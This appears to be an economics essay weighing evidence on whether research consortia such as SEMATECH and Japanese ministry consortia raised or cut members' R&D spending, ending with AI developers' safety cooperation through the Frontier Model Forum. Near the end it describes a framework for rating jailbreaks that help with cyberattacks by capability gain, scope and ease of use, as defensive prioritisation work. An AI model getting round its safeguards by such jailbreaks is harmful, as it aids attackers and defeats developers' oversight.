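In 1992, when the Defense Department was proposing to cut its contribution from $100 million a year to $80 million, GAO, Congress's audit agency, asked members whether they would pay more to fill the gap. Ten of the 12 remaining members were unwilling, though the gap came to less than $2 million each, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). Texas Instruments said it would have to take the money from other work, such as developing new products, and AT&T said it would have to cut internal research projects. Motorola was more flexible and said members would find a solution.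 Digital Equipment did not answer.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Irwin and Klenow's framework. If members had replaced the missing $20 million, SEMATECH's budget would have stayed at $200 million and its research would have been as useful as before. Members would have had no reason to cut their own research, so their total spending should have risen by the extra dues. Texas Instruments and AT&T instead described fixed research budgets, in which any extra money for SEMATECH came out of funding for their own laboratories. NCR told GAO that it put 12% of its chip sales into research, including 1% for SEMATECH, which suggests that it budgeted in a similar way.

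If members did set research budgets as a fixed share of sales, joining SEMATECH would not have changed their research intensity. This matters most for Texas Instruments, because it and Intel dominate the asset-weighted regressions, which give the most consistent evidence that intensity fell. But the members also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were asking Congress to continue the full subsidy, and offering to replace part of it would have weakened their case.

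### What members said they gained

Irwin and Klenow cite a GAO survey of executives as evidence that most members were satisfied. That survey, GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), consists mainly of interviews with seven people from seven of the 14 members. GAO chose them to cover different kinds of company and because they were available. All seven sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, so they were judging a programme they helped to oversee.

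The seven executives were generally satisfied with SEMATECH's priorities and progress, and all said its research had improved their companies' operations. Four had adopted its methods for testing and improving equipment, two had used its factory designs, and two had used its tools for controlling defects. GAO did not report what any of this was worth, or whether it had changed the companies' research spending. One of the seven was from LSI Logic, which announced eight months after GAO published the interviews that it was leaving SEMATECH.

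In 1992, GAO asked every original member of SEMATECH how it rated the return on its contributions, and all but Micron replied.

| Return reported in 1992 | Members |
|---|---|
| Breaking even or better | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
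| No overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |

The answer from Texas Instruments raises a problem for the sharing hypothesis. One benefit a member gets for its dues is research it no longer has to do. If all the benefits Texas Instruments received before 1991 were worth less than its dues, so was the research it saved, and sharing would have left its total research spending slightly higher in those years. But Flamm and Wang's asset-weighted estimates, before correction for bias, show members' research intensity about 2 points lower from 1988 onwards. The two findings are compatible if Texas Instruments counted only improvements in its factories and left out savings on research, but GAO did not say how the companies had worked out their returns.

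Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year, according to a 1992 account by Burrows that Irwin and Klenow cite. The savings appear to be a total and the cost is annual, so dividing one by the other exaggerates the return. If the savings built up over four years, Intel paid about $68 million and got back three to four times its money. That is still a very good return, but the savings are Intel's own estimate, and Intel gave GAO no overall figure in 1992.

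Intel's figure of $200 million to $300 million refers to savings in its factories, from more efficient production and better yields (the percentage of chips on a silicon wafer that work). It is also easy to confuse with the $300 million a year by which Irwin and Klenow estimated that members had cut their research spending, but lower production costs do not reduce a firm's research budget.

Intel's account fits the commitment hypothesis better than the sharing hypothesis, which predicts that members' factories improve no faster than they would have anyway. NCR's statement that SEMATECH had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner also fits the commitment hypothesis better.

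National yield figures offer a rough check. VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, credited SEMATECH with helping American manufacturers close part of the gap with Japan. GAO published the firm's figures, shown below.

| Average yield | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 60% | 67% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Japan | 75% | 79% | 81% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
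| Gap in points | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The yield gap with Japan shrank by ten percentage points between 1987 and 1991, but half of that happened by 1988, when SEMATECH was still building its plant. Japanese yields also had less room to rise as they approached 100%. SEMATECH may have contributed to the later improvement, but national averages include non-members and cannot separate its effect from other changes.

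In *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO concluded that a consortium of this kind could improve an industry's technological position while spending public money properly, but GAO was uncertain whether another industry could repeat the result. It based its conclusions on interviews and SEMATECH's own records, and did not estimate what members would have done without the consortium.

The same review contains some of the best direct evidence of duplicated work. In many cases, members that began discussing their manufacturing problems found that they had been keeping similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. Each had presumably paid to learn what the others already knew, which is consistent with the sharing hypothesis. But one member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted common standards and practices if companies had continued to act alone. That supports the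 commitment hypothesis, since it means that SEMATECH produced something its members would not have paid for separately. GAO's evidence suggests that both effects were real but does not show which was larger.

### The rate of return to members

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, took a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, asked member companies to value their benefits, and calculated an internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the benefits would exactly repay the costs. If a company pays $10 million and receives $15 million one year later, its rate of return is 50%.

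The main difficulty was that members had never kept consistent records of what SEMATECH was worth to them. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, write that companies and consortium managers thought such evaluations would lack rigour and take too much work. Some members were willing to estimate a benefit anyway. When a company was not, Link, Teece and Finan counted its benefit as zero.

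This rule avoids inventing benefits, but it can greatly lower the estimated return. Suppose two companies each pay $10 million and receive $15 million in benefits a year later, but only one is willing to report its benefits. The study then records $20 million of costs and $15 million of benefits, a loss of 25%, when the true return was 50%. Link, Teece and Finan therefore thought their figures were probably too low.

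The method could also make the return look too high, because the sample leaves out any abandoned projects, and completed projects are likely to be more successful than a consortium's projects as a whole. But it could make the return look too low, because companies often waited to install new equipment until they built their next factory, so many benefits had yet to arrive in April 1993. Flamm and Wang distrust the estimates because the companies had no systematic records to base them on.

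Costs were also hard to assign to projects. SEMATECH tracked its payments to outside contractors by project but, according to GAO, did not track salaries and other internal costs that way. It expected to spend $990 million from 1988 to 1992, including $185 million on labour and $214 million on buildings and other capital. The estimated return on a project therefore depends partly on how much of the labour and capital spending a researcher assigns to it.

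Link, Teece and Finan estimated a private return, which covers only members' gains. A social return would include the gains and losses of everyone affected and count the government's money as a cost. If the government pays half the cost of a $20 million project and members gain $15 million a year later, members earn 50% on their $10 million. But the project as a whole loses money unless equipment makers, non-members, chip buyers and the military together gain at least $5 million from it.

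Researchers disagree about whether the military gained. Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, found that the government received no tangible return because it had given up control of the research and could not steer it towards the specialised chips and advanced lithography it wanted. But GAO reported that an etching process from SEMATECH had saved a Navy chip plant considerable development time. The Defense Department also told GAO that its main aim was to strengthen the domestic industry, and that getting technology for its own plants was secondary.

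SEMATECH later made a much larger claim. In Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, a SEMATECH strategist says that members had earned an annual return of 540% and $2 billion in value over five years. That value averages $400 million a year, which would be 540% of about $74 million in annual costs, so the 540% looks like a simple ratio of benefits to costs. Such a ratio is not directly comparable with an internal rate of return. SEMATECH also had an obvious interest in reporting a high number.

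Even an accurate rate of return cannot show whether members cut their research spending, because savings on research and savings in the factory both count as benefits. Link, Teece and Finan did not try to measure how SEMATECH affected members' own research budgets.

### Share prices around technical announcements

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, John Horrigan used share prices to avoid relying on what companies said. His method, an event study, compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the market's overall movement. If a company's shares normally move in line with the market but rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 2 percentage points are an estimate of what investors think the news is worth. One day's price can move for many reasons, so researchers average over many announcements.

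Horrigan looked at SEMATECH's technical announcements. According to Flamm and Wang, he found strong gains for members that made both chips and the systems that use them (IBM, Digital Equipment, Rockwell, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T). He found little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. He also found some evidence that non-members gained.

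Competition could explain why the system makers gained more. If better equipment lowers costs at every chip maker, chip prices fall too, and much of the benefit goes to companies that use chips. A firm that only sells chips gains less because its prices fall along with its costs. But strong gains at companies as large as IBM are a little surprising, because a 1% rise for a company worth $50 billion is $500 million, more than twice SEMATECH's annual budget.

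Irwin and Klenow's sample includes all three of Horrigan's chip makers but none of his five system makers. Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales, and the weak reaction of the chip makers' share prices is another reason to doubt that SEMATECH caused most of that rise. That reaction is less useful for judging whether these firms saved money on research, because share prices respond only to news and investors may have allowed for such savings when the companies joined.

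The gains among non-members suggest that SEMATECH's research had large spillovers. A successful consortium hurts outside chip makers by strengthening their competitors, but it also helps them by giving them access to better equipment and ideas. If their shares rise, investors must expect the benefit to be larger than the harm. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the benefit is larger only when the spillover rate (β) is above one half, which is also when a research cartel raises its members' spending. If the model is a fair guide to SEMATECH, a joint commitment to fund its research should have raised spending, and an agreement to compete less in research is a less likely explanation for any fall in spending.

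This inference is fairly weak. Flamm and Wang describe the gains to non-members as modest. Some of these firms may have gained simply by buying cheaper chips, which is not a research spillover. Investors may also have read a technical success as good news for the whole American industry.

Non-members reported less benefit. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside SEMATECH, and most said they had benefited slightly at best, although five thought it was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive. One of the ten was Cypress Semiconductor. Its chief executive, T.J. Rodgers, complained that SEMATECH was an "exclusive country club" for large firms and had been slow to share its technology, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) likewise argued that even research on shared, early-stage technology created winners and losers.

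Timing may explain much of the difference. Members' exclusive access to new equipment had ended only in late 1991, and much of that equipment was just reaching the market in 1992. Share prices reflect what investors expect, while the executives were describing what they had received so far.

### Members that stayed and members that left

Members' actions are better evidence of SEMATECH's value than their statements. Three of the 14 members had left by early 1993, all complaining about the consortium's shift towards equipment makers. Two of them, Harris and LSI Logic, had already told GAO that their returns were disappointing. Most of the others stayed, and Flamm and Wang report that members together paid more after the subsidy ended than they had before.

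This was a fairly demanding test because each dollar of dues bought half as much research once the government's match ended. Members that continued to pay at the higher price presumably thought the research was worth it. Their behaviour also casts doubt on their answers in 1992, when nearly all refused to pay slightly more to replace a small part of the subsidy.

However, higher total payments do not mean that each original member paid more. SEMATECH had admitted foreign companies by the end of the 1990s, and its members accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than in 1987. Some companies may also have stayed because leaving was hard to reverse. Under the original rules, a company that joined late had to pay dues for every year since SEMATECH began. If the same rule applied to returning members, a company that left and later rejoined would have saved little. SEMATECH's board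 agreed in principle to drop this rule after 1992.

Irwin and Klenow had written in *Sematech: Purpose and Performance* that if members saved money by sharing research, they might replace the government's contribution themselves. SEMATECH's survival is some evidence for the sharing hypothesis, because Irwin and Klenow had described the subsidy as crucial to a consortium based on commitment. But members would also have kept paying if SEMATECH gave them better machines six months before their competitors, even if they saved nothing on research. And if they paid their dues out of a fixed research budget, as several had told Irwin and Klenow, larger payments to SEMATECH would not have changed their total research spending.

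## Spending results from other consortia and from laboratory experiments

Government-sponsored consortia in Japan seem, on average, to have raised their members' research spending, whereas Irwin and Klenow reported that SEMATECH lowered it. But the Japanese estimates depend heavily on which companies joined together, and for members from a single industry, the estimated fall in spending is even larger than SEMATECH's. In laboratory experiments, cooperation has raised research in some markets and lowered it in others.

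### Japan's government-sponsored consortia

Between 1959 and 1992, Japanese ministries sponsored at least 237 research consortia, in which 1,171 companies took part. Most were much smaller than SEMATECH. Those that started between 1980 and 1992 had an average total budget of 9.6 billion yen (about $65 million at 1990 exchange rates), a third of what SEMATECH spent in a single year.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that taking part in these consortia often led companies to spend more on research, even after allowing for the possibility that productive firms join more consortia. The effect was small. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, reported that each additional consortium raised a firm's total annual research spending by about 2%.

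Sakakibara's own study covers a longer period, 1969 to 1994, and only the first consortium each firm joined. She compared 155 firms that joined one with 112 firms from the same industries that did not, and followed each for up to six years before and after the joining date. Like Irwin and Klenow, she gave each firm its own baseline and removed changes common to all firms in a year. She measured total research spending and controlled for sales, whereas Irwin and Klenow measured spending as a share of sales.

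On average, Sakakibara estimated that joining raised a firm's research spending by 10 to 13%, after allowing for the effect of the government subsidy. The average hides a large difference between kinds of consortium. She scored each one for the diversity of its members' main businesses, from 0 if all were in the same industry to nearly 1 if they came from many different industries. With this score, her estimates are roughly:

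Change in research spending = −34% + (72% × diversity) − 11% for an average subsidy

Without a subsidy, joining a single-industry consortium cut a firm's research spending by 34%, and joining the most diverse kind raised it by 38%. Spending rises if the diversity score is above about 0.47, or above about 0.63 with an average subsidy. The average score was 0.8, which gives the rise of about 13% once the subsidy is included.

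These percentages are read directly from an equation in logarithms, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact figures for the two extremes are a fall of 29% and a rise of 46%. For comparison, Irwin and Klenow's typical estimate for SEMATECH is a cut of about 12%, from 12% of sales to 10.6%.

The link between diversity and higher spending held when Sakakibara measured diversity by the technical fields in which members held patents. *The Diversity of R&D Consortia and Firm Behavior* (Sakakibara, 2001), the published version of the study, also finds the link and covers 213 firms. The evidence for a large cut in single-industry consortia is weaker. With the patent measure, the estimated effect of joining a consortium of technically identical firms was still negative, but Sakakibara could not distinguish it from zero.

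There are other reasons to doubt a cut of around 30%. The average diversity score was 0.8, so few consortia can have scored near zero, and the estimate for single-industry consortia extrapolates well beyond most of the data. The cut is also very large relative to the consortia's budgets, which averaged 9.6 billion yen over about seven years, or 1.4 billion yen a year. Even if every yen of that replaced a yen of research at every member (a usefulness parameter, θ, of 1), only firms with research budgets below about 5 billion yen a year could have cut them by 29%.

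In an earlier survey by Sakakibara, senior research managers estimated that their companies had spent, on average, 38% more in the consortium's field than they would have without the consortium. Their total research spending could have changed much less. If a company would otherwise have spent a tenth of its research budget in that field, and it cut nothing elsewhere, its total would have risen by 3.8%.

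### Learning from other industries

Sakakibara attributes the difference between the two kinds of consortium to what members want from each other. Firms in the same industry mostly know the same things and face the same problems, so they join to split the cost of work each would have done anyway (the sharing hypothesis). Firms from different industries join to learn skills they lack. Fibre-optic communications, for example, drew on both optics and electronics.

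Learning of this kind takes research, because an optics company cannot make much use of an electronics company's results unless some of its own staff understand electronics. Economists call the ability to use other people's research "absorptive capacity." Japanese companies commonly set up in-house groups to absorb what a consortium produced, which added to their research spending. In these cases joint research was a complement to in-house research, whereas Irwin and Klenow had assumed it was a substitute.

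Sakakibara built this into a model of two firms that choose both how much research to do and how freely to share it. If their knowledge is different enough and they agree on how much to share but set their own research budgets, both do more research than they would without the agreement. If they also set their budgets jointly, and research lowers costs only slightly, they may do none, because competition no longer forces them to do research that is barely profitable.

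In her numerical example, the distance between the two firms' knowledge runs from 0 to 1. The agreement to share raises research spending only when the distance is above 0.9, but it lowers production costs whenever the distance is above 0.75. Between those two values, the firms spend less on research and still have lower production costs than they would have had alone.

The model also assumes that firms from different industries compete for the same customers, but often they do not. This gives a second reason for diverse consortia to raise spending. A chip maker loses some sales when it helps a rival cut costs but none when it helps a maker of machine tools, so it has less reason to hold back research spending in a diverse consortium.

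Sakakibara uses these results to reconcile SEMATECH with the Japanese evidence. She argues that SEMATECH drew on a narrow set of industries, so its diversity was very small and cost sharing outweighed learning.

That is true of SEMATECH's research, but less clearly true of its members. She scored Japanese consortia by each company's main business, and only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were mainly chip makers. The other eight included makers of computers and telephone equipment. On the standard version of her index (one minus the sum of each industry's squared share of the members), SEMATECH would have scored 0.49 if those eight were all in one industry and 0.78 if each was in a different one. Leaving aside any effect of the subsidy, her equation would predict anything from almost no change in spending to a rise of about 22%.

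The patent measure might also have shown a diverse membership, because IBM and AT&T did research in many fields. But members joined SEMATECH to work on making chips, which all of them already did, and the diversity of their other businesses gave them little to learn from each other about that. Her explanation is plausible if diversity means what members could teach each other about the consortium's own subject, but her scores do not measure that directly.

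Japanese firms may also have had more to gain from learning in consortia than American firms did. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, points out that Japanese researchers rarely moved between companies, companies rarely bought each other, and links between companies and universities were weak. American engineers carried knowledge from one employer to the next without any consortium. A diverse American consortium might therefore raise its members' spending by less than a similar Japanese one would.

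### Firms that were going to spend more anyway

The Japanese results have a selection problem like SEMATECH's, but here it probably biases the estimates upwards. Sakakibara studied why Japanese companies joined consortia and found that they often did so to enter new businesses. A company that had decided to enter a new field was likely to raise its research spending with or without a consortium. It was also likely to choose partners from outside its own industry.

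Suppose a camera maker decides in 1980 to move into electronics. It hires 100 electronics engineers over the next three years, and in 1981 joins a consortium with computer and chip companies. The company would have hired most of the engineers anyway, but because its research spending rises sharply after it joins a diverse consortium, the case still counts as support for Sakakibara's result.

She partly addresses this by using firm baselines, controlling for sales, and choosing comparison firms from the same industries and, where possible, of similar size. These steps do not remove the effect of a change of plan that led a firm both to join and to spend more.

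The ministries made the problem worse by preferring companies with strong research programmes. Sakakibara also found that a company was more likely to join if it had strong research capabilities, had joined consortia before, or met many other companies in its product markets. Any of these traits could be associated with faster growth in research.

The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. The government paid an average of 54 million yen a year per member. For a company with a research budget of 5 billion yen, a 13% rise is 650 million yen a year, twelve times the subsidy. Some companies may have set up large in-house programmes to exploit a small joint project, but this is unlikely to have been typical.

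This may partly explain why Sakakibara's estimate of 10 to 13% is much higher than the 2% from her work with Branstetter. She suggests that the first consortium has the greatest effect because firms get better at learning from others and later need to spend less on learning. Another possibility is that firms were often entering a new field when they joined their first consortium, but not when they joined their fifth. The 2% estimate is probably the safer guide to how one more consortium affects an established company's total research spending.

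### Close technology, distant markets and basic research

Higher spending does not necessarily produce more inventions. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara counted the patents that Japanese companies took out in the fields targeted by consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. Patenting rose more among members than among similar companies that had stayed out. The gain in American patents, which Japanese firms mostly sought for their better ideas, was about 5% in the comparison that did most to remove permanent differences between firms.

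They then asked which consortia did best. The table shows how a member's patenting changed when its consortium was one standard deviation higher on each measure, a typical difference between consortia. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Characteristic of the consortium | Change in members' patents |
|---|---|
| Members work in similar technical fields | About 14% more |
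| Members sell in the same product markets | About 8% fewer |
| Research is more basic, as rated by members' managers | About a third more |

The result for similar technology held in every version of the analysis, but the result for shared product markets was weaker and disappeared in some versions. Managers rated how basic the research was for only 53 consortia, and they did so late in a project or after it had ended, when they already knew how it had turned out.

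Technical similarity helps here, while in Sakakibara's study technical diversity went with a rise in spending. The two findings are compatible because firms that already understand each other's work can use it without much extra research, so they get more inventions for what they spend. Firms from distant fields have to spend more before they can learn from each other. A government that judged consortia by how much they raised members' spending could therefore favour those with the lower return.

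Close competitors have less reason to contribute to a consortium, because a cost saving they share mostly lowers the price their customers pay. This problem is smaller for basic research, because its results are far from any product and nobody yet knows who will profit from them. Basic research also has larger spillovers, which make a rise in members' spending more likely, but the evidence from Japan concerns patents rather than spending. In 1989 SEMATECH shifted towards improving machines already on the market, which is further from basic research and would have made a rise in members' own spending less likely.

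In their patent study, Branstetter and Sakakibara also found signs that members did more in-house research than their accounts with the consortium showed. Companies told them that when a joint project looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel project of their own to be ready to sell the results. A consortium can therefore create duplicate research as well as remove it.

The same pair later studied American consortia in the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program and similarly found that members became more productive at research, especially when their technologies were close. This makes it less likely that the earlier findings were peculiar to Japan, but the evidence is again about patents rather than spending.

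### What people do when they play competing firms

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the selection problem, because the researcher decides which players can cooperate. Players act as two competing firms, choose how much to invest in research, and earn real money in proportion to their profits. The researcher also sets the spillover rate, β, which nobody can observe directly in a real industry.

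Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, ran one of these experiments with 114 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They played 35 rounds in 57 fixed pairs, without knowing who their opponent was. Players set a price in every round but chose their research once every five rounds. Research lowered a player's own unit cost, and spillovers to the opponent were either complete (β = 1) or absent (β = 0).

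In half of the treatments, players could also propose a contract that fixed the same amount of research for both. The contract was binding if the other player accepted it, but players could not make binding agreements on prices. Under the theory, a version of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model in which firms set prices, contracts should cut research when there are no spillovers and raise it when spillovers are complete. The table gives average research per player, measured by the reduction in unit cost.

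| | No contracts: theory | No contracts: players | Contracts: theory | Contracts: players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers (β = 0) | 17.4 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| Full spillovers (β = 1) | 4.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 17.4 |

With full spillovers, contracts raised research by 64%. The theory predicted an increase, but players did far more research than it predicted, both with and without contracts. Because the cost of research rose with the square of the amount, spending probably more than doubled.

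With no spillovers, the option of a contract should in theory have cut research by almost half, but on average it made no difference. Weak incentives do not explain this, because an agreement would have raised profit by only about 3% with or without spillovers. The averages mix periods with and without a contract, which may partly explain the result. Sellers who keep prices high also gain more from lower costs, so players who had managed to do so may have wanted more research than the theory predicts.

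Suetens found that players set prices significantly closer to the monopoly price when they had a research contract than when they had none. With full spillovers, average unit costs were about 13.6 lower when contracts were available, but the average price was 93.5 in both treatments, so on average the players kept the whole saving. If they had competed as before, the price should have fallen by about 10.

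This weakens the usual case for letting firms cooperate when spillovers are high, which is that customers gain from lower prices. Suetens cites Vonortas's study of real ventures formed under the National Cooperative Research Act, which suggests that firms have more scope for collusion when they meet in several research projects and several markets. But students in fixed pairs may collude more easily than the 14 members of SEMATECH, whose by-laws barred the consortium from discussing prices.

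The kind of agreement also matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, Suetens let some players discuss their research without signing anything. When spillovers were complete, players who could talk moved towards the amount of research that was best for both. In every other case, players moved towards the amount each would choose alone. Talk was therefore enough to raise research when spillovers were complete, but not to cut it when they were lower. Self-interest alone does not explain the difference, because a player could gain by breaking a promise either to raise research or to cut it.

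Binding contracts had a stronger effect. In an experiment Suetens published in 2005, players could sign contracts on research but did not set prices. The contracts led players to cooperate both with full spillovers and without any. When there were no spillovers, cooperating meant doing less research. Together, the experiments suggest that firms find it easier to agree to do more research than to do less, unless they can enforce the agreement.

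In these experiments, as in the model behind them, partners can set all of their research jointly, and there is no duplicated work for cooperation to remove. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about joint commitments but very little about the sharing hypothesis.

### Subsidies that reward joining and subsidies that reward spending

A subsidy can make cooperation more common and still reduce research. Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Public subsidies and cooperation in research and development*, using an experiment in which pairs of players could invest in inventing a new product. Investing more raised the chance of success. If the two cooperated, they shared the cost, and both could sell the product if the project succeeded. If they didn't cooperate, each invested alone and might end up as the only seller. Players were randomly matched with a new anonymous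 partner in each of 25 rounds.

The researchers created six markets by combining low or high spillovers with three levels of competition. They then repeated all six with a fixed payment to players who cooperated. Without the payment, players were on average 10 percentage points more willing to cooperate when spillovers were high, and 20 points less willing when competition was stronger.

Competition also affects how much research a cooperating pair will do. Suppose the only seller of a new product would earn $100 million. If competition is mild, two sellers might earn $45 million each, so a joint project is worth $90 million to the pair. If competition is fierce, they might earn only $20 million each, so the joint project is worth $40 million. When competition is fierce, a firm working alone still has a chance at $100 million, so cooperation removes much of the reason to invest.

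In the markets where the payment was large enough to change the best strategy, it made players 36 points more willing to cooperate, but the average investment rate of those who cooperated because of it fell by up to 6 points. The payment didn't depend on how much they invested, so it gave them a reason to join a project without giving them a reason to invest more in it. Acconcia and colleagues consider such payments redundant where spillovers were high enough for players to cooperate anyway.

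A subsidy tied to additional research can make a project profitable when a fixed payment would not. Suppose a project would cost a firm $10 million and bring in $8 million. A fixed payment of $5 million for joining a consortium makes the firm richer but leaves the project unprofitable. If the government instead refunds 30% of the cost of any extra research, the project costs the firm $7 million and becomes profitable. SEMATECH's subsidy was closer to the fixed payment, because the government matched members' dues rather than their spending on in-house research.

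In Japan, Sakakibara found that a doubling of the subsidy was associated with 3.6% lower research spending. This suggests that public money partly replaced private money, but the 11% fall she attributes to an average subsidy is too large for simple replacement at most big companies. An 11% cut would equal a subsidy of 54 million yen a year only at a firm that spent about 500 million yen on research. At a firm with ten times that budget, each yen of subsidy would have displaced about ten yen of private money. Larger subsidies may have gone to consortia that differed in some other way.

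Tax breaks complicate the Japanese evidence further. According to Sakakibara, companies in the most formal type of consortium could write off research equipment faster and paid less property tax on it. Those benefits grew with a company's spending, so they gave it a reason to spend more whether or not it learned from its partners. Japan was also phasing out direct subsidies to individual companies, which had to form consortia if they wanted substantial public money. Some may have joined mainly to get that money.

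Field studies elsewhere have also produced conflicting results. Acconcia and colleagues cite Czarnitzki and colleagues (2007), who found that incentives to cooperate raised companies' research spending while subsidies for individual research did not. They also cite Crescenzi and colleagues (2020) and Cantabene and Grassi (2018) among studies in which subsidies for cooperation crowded out companies' own investment. Differences in competition, spillovers or subsidy terms could explain the conflict, but researchers can rarely tell from company accounts which was responsible.

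### The estimates compared

The table includes only results on participants' own research and leaves out those on patents. The rows use different scales. The Japanese figures are changes in a company's total research spending, while the experimental ones are changes in how much players chose to invest.

| Study | Design | Condition | Effect on participants' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branstetter and Sakakibara | Japanese company accounts, 1983–89 | One more consortium | Rise of about 2% |
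| Sakakibara | 267 Japanese firms, 1969–94 | First consortium, average mix of members | Rise of 10–13% |
| | | Single industry, before subsidy | Fall of 34%, not robust |
| | | Most diverse, before subsidy | Rise of 38% |
| Suetens | 57 pairs of students, binding contracts | Full spillovers | Rise of 64% |
| | | No spillovers | No change |
| Suetens | Pairs of players, talk only | Full spillovers | Rise towards the cooperative level |
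| | | Lower spillovers | No lasting move from the competitive level |
| Acconcia and colleagues | Pairs of players, fixed payment for cooperating | Payment large enough to change the best strategy | Fall of up to 6 points in the investment rate |

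## How AI developers pool safety work today

AI developers work together far less on safety than chip makers did on research through SEMATECH. Their main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry association that mostly writes guidance and passes information between its members. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), while SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. A separate fund pays outside researchers, and three of the largest developers plan a new body to set common rules for testing models.

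### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It deals with "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones, and with severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, published in July 2026, describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. That description leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which the article also describes as close to the frontier.

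The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that members' fees fund the Forum. If the six members split the 2025 total equally, each paid $500,000. A chip maker with $10 billion in sales would have paid SEMATECH the maximum of $15 million, thirty times as much before allowing for inflation. In the last two financial years, 55% to 61% of the Forum's spending went on its programmes, so it probably spent less than $2 million a year on them.

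According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, to join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years. Members have to provide evidence that they support safety research, including tests by outsiders, but the rules set no minimum amount, so a company could meet them while cutting its own safety budget.

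The Frontier Model Forum does most of its work in meetings, not laboratories. In biology, for example, experts from member companies meet outside specialists in working groups, and the Forum publishes guidance based on the discussions. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them secure. Anyone can read these, including competitors that pay no fees. Four of the Forum's six board members hold policy or public affairs posts at their companies, which suits a body that works mainly on standards.

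Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the Forum's members privately tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is the Forum's closest equivalent to a research joint venture, in which firms share results. If one developer finds a way around its model's safeguards, it can warn five others whose models may have the same flaw. But the agreement covers a narrow class of findings, and each company still sets its own research budget.

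### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, two companies can judge the same jailbreak differently, and both may waste effort on minor flaws and delay fixing serious ones.

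The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each one from 0 to 3 on four scales. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) describes the two ends of each scale.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
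| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs costly computing or privileged access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high that rating can go. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to crash a website by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so unless the jailbreak produces a better one, it scores 0 for capability gain and gets a low priority, however easy it is to use.

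Capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak could score 3 in 2026 and 0 in 2028. The ratings can help a company decide what to fix first, but they would be a poor way to track whether safeguards improve over the years.

Security experts from the member companies wrote the framework, and outsiders can use it. It is unclear how much of it was new joint work. Anthropic had already published its own draft, written with partners in its Glasswing programme, and Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm a connection. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which is the main requirement for a common scale. Even if they do, each developer will have to find and fix jailbreaks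 in its own models at its own expense.

### Grants to outside researchers

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of developers pooling money for research. The Forum's four founding members set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

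The Frontier Model Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million, while the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as "$10 million+". Neither separates the companies' money from the philanthropists'. Even if the four companies had paid the full $12 million over three years, each would have paid $1 million a year, the same as SEMATECH's minimum dues.

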